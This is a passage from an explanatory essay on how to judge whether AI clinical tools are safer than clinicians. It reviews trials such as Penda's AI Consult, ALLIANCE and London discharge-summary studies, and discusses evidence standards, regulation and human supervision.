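The answers can differ even within one study. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. On a five-point scale for completeness, notes that physicians wrote by themselves averaged 4.03, AI drafts 4.34, and notes that physicians wrote with AI help 4.23. The AI therefore beat the physicians by 0.31 points and helped them improve by 0.20, but the notes they produced with it were 0.11 points less complete than its own drafts. (Some of what they left out may not have been worth including.)

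A developer who has made only one of these comparisons can't use it to answer the other two questions. The MASAI trial, for example, supports using AI to assist radiologists but not to replace them.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates AI Consult, a tool that advised clinicians while they treated real patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the medical record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can then ignore the advice. The study therefore compares clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't.

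Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, the 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. That makes 39,579 visits, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 in four areas, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

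| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

When Korom and colleagues allowed for clustering by clinician and for differences between clinics, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors barely changed and remained significant, but the reduction in testing errors was no longer significant.

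The physicians on the panel often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. If they were equally unreliable for both groups, the true reductions are probably larger than the measured ones. But the panel could see only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer could look worse than one who recorded it after a reminder from the tool. This is most likely to affect the history and examination scores, which improved the most.

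The trial tested coaching and feedback as well as software. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, and the interval ran from 11.1% lower to 3.0% higher. During that month, Penda revised the tool's instructions and made it faster. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The share stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the tool ran silently.

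The other clinicians did not get this coaching, so the trial can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the tool. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching may get a result closer to the first month's. Korom and colleagues regard the coaching as essential to the tool's success.

Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before it pointed them out. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%. One clinician reported a "ripple effect on non users of AI". If colleagues without the tool did improve, the measured benefit is smaller than the true benefit.

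The median visit took 16.4 minutes of a clinician's time with the tool and 13.0 without it. In a busy clinic this could mean longer waits, which the error ratings don't measure. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the physicians who rated the notes.

### From errors to patients

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The p-value was 0.234, so the study did not show that patients recovered more often in the AI group. Without adjusting for clustering, the data are compatible with a difference between about 1 percentage point in the tool's favour and 0.2 points against it.

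The study could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. If the share of patients not feeling better had truly fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did, the study would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. Outcome data were also missing for more than 60% of visits in each group.

These figures show that a surrogate can differ widely from an outcome. The panel found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet fewer than one in twenty of the patients who answered the call said they weren't better. Many of the errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, must have done no harm that a patient would notice within eight days.

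Whether patients later seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading outcome measure. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than patients who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that people judge their care partly by whether they get the medicine they think they need. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore look harmful on this measure.

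### Seven safety reports against five

Penda's staff filed seven patient safety reports about visits in the AI group and five about visits in the other group. That is 3.4 reports per 10,000 visits with the tool and 2.6 without it, a ratio of 1.29. One patient died in each group.

The conditional binomial test described for car crashes also works here. The AI group had 52% of the visits, so if the tool made no difference, that group would have had about 6.2 of the 12 reports on average. It had seven, which gives a p-value of 0.89. The 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.35 to 5.2, so the tool might have cut the rate of such incidents by about two-thirds or increased it fivefold.

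If the tool made no difference, a study would need about 65 reports for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the report rate. At the rate in this study, that would take about 215,000 visits, and ruling out a 30% increase would take about 1.5 million. Someone also has to notice a problem and decide to report it, so the number of reports may not follow the number of injuries.

Korom and colleagues therefore examined what happened in each case. In three of the five reports from the group without the tool, the tool had produced red alerts, hidden from clinicians, that might have prevented the problem. One concerned a young adult with chest pain who died. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, the tool gave a warning that the clinician did not see or follow. One of these patients was an infant with low oxygen levels, who died during the first month, when red alerts did not appear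 reliably. In three others, the tool failed to suggest a safer choice. In the seventh, the record lacked information the tool needed.

They found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, zero cases in 20,589 visits is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 6,900, or up to 58 cases a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits. This calculation assumes that staff reported every case. The claim that the alerts could have prevented both deaths rests on reviewers' judgement about actions that were not taken, and the reviewers knew how the patients had fared.

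### Intention-to-treat analysis

Some clinicians who have access to a tool don't use it. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in their assigned group, so it estimates the effect of providing the tool, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

The seemingly more direct comparison of users with non-users gives up the benefit of randomisation, because people choose whether to use the tool. Suppose 60% of clinicians are careful and make errors in 4% of cases, and 40% are hurried and make errors in 9%. Half of the clinicians get a tool that has no effect, and only the careful ones use it.

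| Analysis | With the tool | Without the tool | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to treat | 6.0% | 6.0% | None |
| Users against everyone else | 4.0% | 6.9% | 42% |

The useless tool appears to prevent 42% of errors because careful people chose to use it. The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is, for example if clinicians consult it only when they are stuck.

Selecting cases by what happened after random assignment can also bias the comparison. Korom and colleagues report a 31.5% reduction in diagnostic errors among visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, about twice the reduction across all visits. But clinicians with the tool were learning to avoid red alerts, so the visits in which they still got one may differ from red-alert visits in the other group.

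Intention-to-treat analysis can understate the harm a tool causes when clinicians don't use it for every patient. If a tool causes two extra injuries per 100 uses and clinicians use it for 40% of patients, the analysis will show only 0.8 extra injuries per 100 patients. With enough data, the tool would pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin. That result would be correct at 40% use but would no longer apply if use rose to 90%. A trial should therefore report how often clinicians used the tool.

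### NOHARM's randomised crossover

The randomised study by Wu and colleagues illustrates the difference between having access to AI and using it. In the study, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, giving 606 responses. Each physician wrote two plans with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI.

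This is a crossover design, in which each physician works under every condition. It removes most of the effect of differences in skill between physicians, but what a physician learns from the AI on one case can carry over to a later case handled without it. Wu and colleagues varied the order of the conditions to balance this effect.

In the intention-to-treat analysis, access to AI produced gains that Wu and colleagues call modest. Physicians had access to the study's GPT-5.4 assistant for 404 responses but exchanged messages with it on only 222, and 29 of the 101 physicians never messaged it at all. The gap between users and non-users was larger, but it is weaker evidence of the AI's effect, for the reason given above.

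Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did not score higher. They left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the assistant's alone. Nobody has tested whether physicians can achieve this in practice, where they would have to recognise which suggestions to trust.

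The assisted physicians also scored below many AI systems working alone, which suggests that having a physician write the final plan made it worse on this benchmark. Some of the gap may be due to the grader's strictness about advice that a plan only implies.

The physicians worked from written cases and no one carried out their plans, so no patient was affected. The randomisation supports the conclusion that access to AI caused the physicians to write better plans by the experts' standards, but not that it prevented injuries.

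### A certified diagnostic tool that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial, published as a preprint in late August 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system with European certification for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with or without the system. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except language models.

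| | With Prof. Valmed | Control group | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

The time saving was significant, but neither difference in accuracy between the two groups of physicians was. Both groups had given a diagnosis before consulting anything. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the AI group and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the control group. In a study of the AI group alone, the 11-point gain would have appeared to come from the software, but the control group improved just as much using other resources.

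The trial does not show that the two methods are equally accurate. Even without allowing for clustering, the interval for the difference in the accuracy of first diagnoses runs from about 14 percentage points worse with the software to 10 points better. The trial also used only three cases (Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever), so it provides little evidence about rheumatology as a whole, however many physicians diagnose them.

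The researchers concluded that the software may be most valuable for efficiency, and that "overconfidence and overreliance remain key safety concerns". They did not claim that it reduces harm. In the AI group, average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well above the 33% accuracy. Yesil Science warns of "rapid, highly confident errors", but the trial is weak evidence that the software itself made doctors overconfident, because confidence also exceeded accuracy in the control group and did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence of over-reliance came from exploratory analyses.

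In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, however, students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*). They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without the model. Whether people improve on a system's accuracy, and whether it saves them time, evidently depends on the people, the system and how they use it.

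### Discharge summaries in London

A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. In November 2026, Goldsmith and colleagues published a comparison of AI-generated and clinician-written summaries from five London hospitals. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes 1,294 hospital stays between September 2022 and September 2023. The researchers used the original clinician's summary for 649 stays and a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for the other 645. Twelve doctors assessed the summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

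| | AI drafts | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with minor edits or none | 92% | 70% |
| Scored 3 or more for potential harm, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Scored 3 or more for potential harm, follow-up plan | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The AI drafts easily met the non-inferiority margin the researchers had set in advance, and their 22-point lead in approvals is too large to be due to chance. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes the drafts as "less likely to contain potentially harmful missing or inaccurate information". This claim concerns potential harm, because the patients had left hospital years earlier and their doctors had acted on the clinicians' summaries, so the AI drafts could not have helped or hurt them. More than a quarter of the drafts also reached the same potential harm score.

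Imperial announces the result under a heading about "AI-assisted summaries", which mixes up two of the comparisons. The study compared the system's drafts with clinicians' work, but Imperial intends clinicians to check and edit each draft before signing it. This review might make the summaries safer by removing errors, or less safe if clinicians cut useful details or stop reading carefully.

The result may also depend on how good the human summaries are. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a 2025 study at a Dutch hospital, compared both kinds of summary for each of 292 cases. The AI summaries were less complete than the physicians' but about as correct. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI summaries.

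Imperial's next step is to study the summaries in practice. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a 10-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used AI drafts for patients they were discharging. Across 384 discharges, they included AI text in 57% of their final notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). A trial of real-world safety would have to track outcomes after the final notes go out, such as missed tests, medication errors and return visits to hospital.

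## How strong the evidence should be

A hospital with a promising study, or a regulator with a fleet's crash record, still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Many earlier claims about AI and clinicians went well beyond what the studies supported, which is a reason for caution.

### How earlier claims have fared

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared AI systems with expert clinicians at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, researchers described AI as at least comparable to the clinicians. In 23 abstracts, they claimed it was superior, and none of those 23 mentioned a need for further prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of using old records. Only six of the studies had tested a system in a working clinic, and the typical study compared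 it with four experts. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias.

The review also found two completed randomised trials, one of which shows how much an AI system's accuracy can fall in practice. In that trial, which involved 350 children at eye clinics in China, the system got 87% of cataract diagnoses and 71% of treatment recommendations right, down from 98% and 93% in an earlier, non-randomised test. Senior consultants in the trial got 99% and 97% right. In the other trial, doctors who used an AI polyp detector during colonoscopy found precancerous growths in 29% of patients, compared with 20% for doctors without it.

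Those systems are now old, but a later review found similar weaknesses in research on language models. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024, of which only 17 compared the models with physicians.

| Physicians compared with AI | Physicians' lead in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
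|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The models appear to match non-experts, but the interval is so wide that they could have been 15 points worse or 14 points better. Most of the studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the averages are weak evidence of what current models can do.

A better model doesn't fix problems with study design. Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or nobody could check whether the model had seen the cases in training. Two of the studies used only six cases. A statistical check also suggested that researchers were more likely to publish some results than others (publication bias).

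News coverage can add to the exaggeration. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of three newspapers, found that they tended to present AI systems as outperforming human experts. Some recent reporting is more careful. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* covered two systems that did well in studies published in *Nature*, and included the caveat "none of the patients were real" in its headline.

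Leaving the comparator or the setting out of a claim is an ethical problem as well as a statistical one, because it can mislead patients. Journal editors and peer reviewers are well placed to prevent this by asking authors to state both in the title or abstract, which is all that many readers see.

### What the reporting checklists require

Researchers have written different checklists for what reports on different types of study should contain. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a systematic review, describes these checklists as complementary rather than interchangeable.

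| Checklist | Type of study | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, how the researchers evaluated the system, and whether it is biased against some groups |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use in live care | Who the intended users are, how they worked with the system, and what errors occurred |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The skills users need, the handling of inputs and outputs, how people and the system interacted, and an analysis of errors |
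| RAVE (2025) | Crash records of driverless cars | How well the human benchmark matches the fleet, and how openly the researchers report their choices |

The medical checklists build on older ones. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which compares several of them, STARD-AI has 18 new or modified items and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to an existing list of 25. DECIDE-AI has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* turned DECIDE-AI items into a score out of 28 by splitting some into parts, and used that score to audit published studies of AI for that eye disease.

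In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and Kidd (2025) and colleagues from universities, insurers and the industry make 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). Several contributors worked for Waymo or Cruise, developers with an interest in the results of such studies. But two came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), and a published standard makes it easier for outsiders to criticise a developer's own analysis. The checklist should also help readers judge the quality of a study, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024).

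None of these checklists was designed for the automated judges that now grade many comparisons between AI systems and clinicians. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes checklist items for them. Researchers would report the judge's exact version and instructions, including any grading criteria they considered and dropped. For yes-or-no ratings, they would publish the full table of agreement between the judge and the clinicians. They would also report results separately for cases on which clinicians agreed and cases on which they split, and check whether a different defensible answer key would change the conclusion. That last check would be especially useful for ratings of harm, on which experts often disagree.

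Reporting checklists such as CONSORT-AI improve reports, but they don't set a minimum standard of evidence. A study of 20 patients can follow every item on the checklist and still be far too small to show that a system is safe. How much evidence is enough depends on what happens if the decision is wrong, and people disagree about that.

### The cost of waiting

The argument for early approval begins with the people whom human drivers and doctors already injure every day. If an AI system would injure fewer, each month of further testing allows injuries that the system could have prevented, and these matter as much as the injuries a faulty system would cause. A regulator should therefore approve the system as soon as it is better than current practice, even if it is far from perfect.

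In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades.

The best reply is that these scenarios take the cars' true safety as given, but a regulator has to estimate it. If a fleet's death rate were 10% below the American average, the fleet would have to drive about 70 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this. For injury crashes, which are much more common, about 200 million miles would be enough, using Waymo's benchmark for the human rate. But a 10% advantage is small compared with the possible biases. If a fleet had 10% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after the usual correction for unreported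 human crashes, it would have 32% more without the correction.

The RAND argument establishes that a small advantage is worth having, but not that a regulator could recognise one in time to act on it. A large advantage can remain even if several doubtful assumptions are wrong at once, as Waymo's lead on injury crashes does. The case against waiting is therefore strongest where the measured benefit is large.

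### Why matching the average may be too little

Other people think an AI system should have to do much better than the average human. One reason is that its mistakes are correlated. A careless doctor endangers only their own patients, but a fault in a widely used system can affect everyone who uses it. The harm can also grow quickly, since a developer can install new software in thousands of clinics overnight. And much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, such as pedestrians in the path of a driverless taxi.

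Correlation between errors can make very large numbers of injuries more likely without changing the expected number. If 1,000 clinicians each independently have a 1% chance of a bad habit that injures 100 patients a year, on average ten will have it and will injure 1,000 patients a year. The total will almost never exceed 2,000. If one system with a 1% chance of the same fault replaces them all, the expected number of injuries is still 1,000, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100,000.

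A defender of the system can answer that the expected harm is the same, and that pedestrians never agreed to be near drunk drivers either. A fault shared by every copy of a program is also easier to correct, because one update can fix them all, while retraining 1,000 careless clinicians could take years.

That answer is convincing only if somebody notices the fault. A car that keeps hitting the same kind of barrier will attract attention within days. A triage tool that misses early signs of cancer might not, because the patients will turn up months later at different hospitals. Correlated errors are therefore a better reason to limit how fast a system spreads than to require it to outperform people by a particular margin. If the system in the example had started in ten clinics, the same fault would have injured at most 1,000 patients in its first year.

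The objection about imposed risk is harder to answer with an average, because a system could reduce total injuries while shifting some of them from drivers to pedestrians, or from one group of patients to another. Whoever approves the system should know whether that has happened, which requires measuring harm separately for the people who don't choose to use it.

### The standard applied to existing care

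Another complaint is that critics hold AI to a standard that no one applies to doctors. Rowe, in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, notes that estimated rates of diagnostic error in healthcare are 10–15% and that people also die because care comes too late, yet nobody tells patients to avoid their doctor for these reasons. If the possibility of error ruled out AI advice, it would also rule out ordinary care. Rowe concludes that AI advice should be compared with the care that people can actually get, and some people can only get a place on a waiting list.

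This is a good argument against dismissing AI merely because it makes mistakes, but it doesn't show that AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors. Doctors are also subject to safeguards that a diagnostic error rate doesn't measure. They train under supervision, need a licence, and can lose it or be sued. Rowe would reply that much of the health service's existing technology has no such safeguards, and cites a figure that 70% of NHS digital health technologies lack documented safety assurance. But that is at least as good a reason to check the existing technology as it is to be less strict about new technology.

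Rowe's own figures also show why access alone may not justify a tool. About one in seven people in Britain use a chatbot for health advice instead of seeing a family doctor, and a quarter of those cite waiting times. The tool in the earlier example, which harms 5% of its users, reduces total harm only if more than 37.5% of them would otherwise have gone without care. If only the quarter who cite waiting times would have gone without care, that tool would increase total harm, but one that harmed 3% of its users would still reduce it. The argument from access depends on evidence about how good the tool is and what its users would otherwise have done.

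### How much confidence a decision needs

All three arguments are partly about the relative cost of two mistakes, approving a system that is more harmful than people and delaying one that is less harmful. A simple calculation shows how those costs determine the confidence that a decision needs. Let

- q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system is safer than current practice
- W be the extra injuries from wrongly approving it, until someone notices and withdraws it
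- D be the injuries that it would have prevented during the delay, if it is safer

Approving now does more good than waiting, on average, if q × D is greater than (1 − q) × W. This gives

required confidence = W / (W + D)

Suppose a triage tool would prevent 100 injuries a year if it is safer than the clinicians and cause 300 extra injuries a year if it isn't. A study to settle the question would take a year, and a hospital that wrongly approved the tool would also need a year to discover the mistake. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

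| Situation | W | D | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Monitoring would reveal the mistake in two months | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| The study takes three years | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| The mistake would go unnoticed for ten years | 3,000 | 100 | 97% |
| Causing an injury counts as twice as bad as failing to prevent one | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The required confidence ranges from 33% to 97% for the same tool. A fixed requirement of 95% would make sense if a wrong approval did 19 times as much harm as a delay. Good monitoring greatly lowers the requirement, which is a reason to pay for it. A 33% requirement is still uncomfortable because it allows a hospital to use a tool that is probably worse than its clinicians. The formula permits this because the hospital would catch the mistake quickly.

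Unlike a p-value, q also depends on how plausible the claim was before the study. In the running example, the tool's advantage was 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.80. The table shows how that result would change three starting beliefs. The first gives every possible difference equal weight, and the other two are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Belief before the study | Probability that the tool is safer |
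|---|---|
| Any difference is equally likely | 97% |
| Probably about as safe as the clinicians | 93% |
| Probably about 1 point worse | 80% |

The result wasn't statistically significant, but even the hospital that expected the tool to be worse could now reasonably approve it in the case first described, which requires a probability of 75%. It could not if a mistake would go unnoticed for ten years. These probabilities account only for chance. If the judges graded the tool too kindly, the true probability is lower, and the hospital has to use its judgment to decide by how much.

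Hospitals can also test the tool on some patients before deciding whether to approve it for all of them. Suppose a hospital is only 60% confident that the tool is safer. Full approval would then cause an expected 60 extra injuries in the first year (0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100), while a randomised trial that uses the tool for a tenth of patients would cause an expected 6. If the trial settled the question, the hospital would have a 60% chance of preventing 100 injuries in every later year. A trial this size can therefore be worthwhile even when full approval isn't, provided that the patients agree to take part.

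### What laws and regulators ask for

*Better Than Whom?*, an article on driverless cars in the newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that the industry, its critics and its regulators measure the cars against different standards. The official standards also differ from one another.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making Britain's roads safer than they would be without driverless cars. The wording resembles British careless driving law, which judges drivers by what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that standard to one driver's conduct on one occasion, but turning it into a crash rate is much harder because mileage figures for better drivers are missing. The Act sets no margin or confidence level.

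Germany's standard comes from an ethics commission that the transport ministry appointed. In 2017 the commission wrote that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. The standard compares automated cars with all human driving, so a car could meet it and still be less safe than a careful driver. The commission's rules are advisory. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving instead lists technical functions that a car must have, such as a system for avoiding accidents.

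In the United States, FDA's requirements for software that reads medical images depend on what the software does. If it marks suspicious areas for a radiologist, the rules for several common types require evidence that readers perform better with it than the same kind of reader does without it, usually from a multi-reader study. In 2018 FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a specialist reading them. Its trial of 900 primary care patients had targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and the system reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The trial compared the system's results with expert grading of more detailed images. It did not measure how well eye doctors would have done in its place, so it can't show that the system is safer than they are.

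| Standard | Comparator | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | Careful and competent drivers, and roads without the cars | Left to the safety principles |
| German ethics commission | Human driving overall | A promised reduction in harm |
| FDA, software that assists a reader | Readers without the software | Accuracy in a reader study |
| FDA, IDx-DR | Fixed targets for accuracy | A prospective trial |

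None of these standards requires proof, at a stated level of confidence, that a system causes fewer injuries than human practitioners. Under the two medical standards, products are therefore easier to test before patients use them, but authorisation is not evidence that a system is safer than people.

Being safer than people may not be enough. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), a Virginia Tech study, says there are several difficulties with the common view that driverless cars are safe enough once they are safer than human drivers, including the choice of an appropriate human benchmark. Waymo treats whether a car is safer than people and whether it is safe enough as separate questions. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's goal as the "absence of unreasonable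 risk". The criteria for the car's driving consider how severe a crash could be and the car's role in the conflict, for example whether it created the danger or had to respond to someone else's mistake.

Evidence of fewer crashes is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a car's risk is acceptable. A car with 80% fewer injury crashes than people would still be unacceptable if it regularly ignored the signals at railway crossings. A release too new to have a crash record may be safe enough to try on a few streets if tests and simulation support it. Waymo sets its own criteria and decides whether it has met them, which is the weakness of its approach. Its crash record is a useful outside check on those decisions, but only after its cars have driven enough miles.

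### When a better system creates a duty to use it

If an AI system is safer than doctors, a patient harmed when a doctor didn't use it might argue that the doctor was negligent. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that statistical performance alone shouldn't create a duty to use such a system. The duty should arise only if an institution has endorsed the system and doctors have enough meaningful information about it to judge the individual patient's case.

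One of Berz's concerns is that a good overall average can hide systematic harm to minority groups. Suppose a system cuts the rate of missed diagnoses from 6% to 4% for 90% of patients but raises it from 6% to 12% for the other 10%. The overall rate falls from 6% to 4.8%, but a legal duty to follow the system would oblige doctors to use it even on patients for whom it doubles the risk. Doctors who knew the rate for each group could use the system only for the patients it helps, which would lower the overall rate further, to 4.2%.

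Berz holds AI to a stricter standard than doctors apply to some other treatments. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials support their use, even though nobody fully understands how they work. If trials of an AI system showed a large benefit in every important group of patients, it would be hard to justify withholding it merely because it can't explain its advice. The requirement for institutional endorsement is easier to defend, because a single doctor can't check a developer's statistics.

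Developers and hospitals also have a practical reason to keep good records. According to Berz, courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. A court may therefore do so against a hospital that can't say which version of a system gave the advice or what threshold it used.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would have more serious consequences and when fewer people could catch it. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each use.

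| Claim or use | Reasonable minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Research headline | A fair comparison on stated cases, with a named comparator, a fixed threshold and a confidence interval |
| Silent trial in a hospital | The same result on cases from that hospital, with no sign of leakage |
| Advice to a clinician who decides | A prospective trial of clinicians with and without the system, including how often they used it and what errors it introduced |
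| Replacing a person in a narrow task | A trial or a large record of the system working alone, with limits on each serious kind of harm and follow-up of the cases it defers |
| Replacing people generally | Measured harm in many settings and groups, tested again for each important new version |

A headline needs the least evidence because its claim can be narrow. One good study can support the headline "An AI system diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than 20 generalists." The claim that "AI is safer than doctors" belongs in the last row, and no medical study described so far comes close to supporting it.

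The safety of supervised use depends on the clinician noticing bad advice and rejecting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that regulators rely too heavily on this safeguard. It describes a specialist who believes a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the tool's advice, the patient could receive unnecessary care. Rejecting the advice means taking time to explain and document the decision, and the specialist could be liable if the tool is right. Busy clinicians have to make such choices many times a day, about systems whose workings they can't inspect.

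Supervision can also make a good system worse. In the running example, the tool made unsafe decisions in 4.5% of cases. If a supervising clinician corrected 60% of those but made 2% of the safe decisions unsafe, the final rate would be about 3.7%. If the clinician made 3% of the safe decisions unsafe, it would be about 4.7%, slightly higher than without supervision. Because most of the tool's decisions are safe, a low rate of bad corrections can offset a high rate of good ones.

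In an August 2026 essay, reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predicted that this will become a general problem. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding AI improved results when people were better than the AI alone, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better, and a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical tasks by itself by 2030.

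*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. It accepts that AI alone can beat people using AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such studies don't reflect the whole of clinical practice. Two of its authors also have financial interests in the field: one runs an AI health company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that human supervision always makes a system safer. However, removing the supervisor from a real clinic requires a trial that compares the system alone with the supervised system on outcomes that include rare injuries.

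A typical study is far too small to show that serious injuries are rare enough. Suppose a hospital wants to let a tool discharge low-risk patients by itself, and will accept at most one serious injury in 10,000. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 discharges without one. A study of 1,000 patients with no serious injuries would rule out only rates above about one in 330. The hospital could collect the larger sample during supervised use by logging the tool's advice before the clinician sees each patient. But if clinicians override the tool for 500 of the 30,000 patients, the hospital won't know what would have happened to those 500 if the tool's advice had been followed, and they are probably the patients most at risk. Expert review can fill part of that gap. The hospital could then start by letting the tool discharge only the types of patient for whom clinicians almost never overrode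 it, and decide in advance how many injuries would make it stop.
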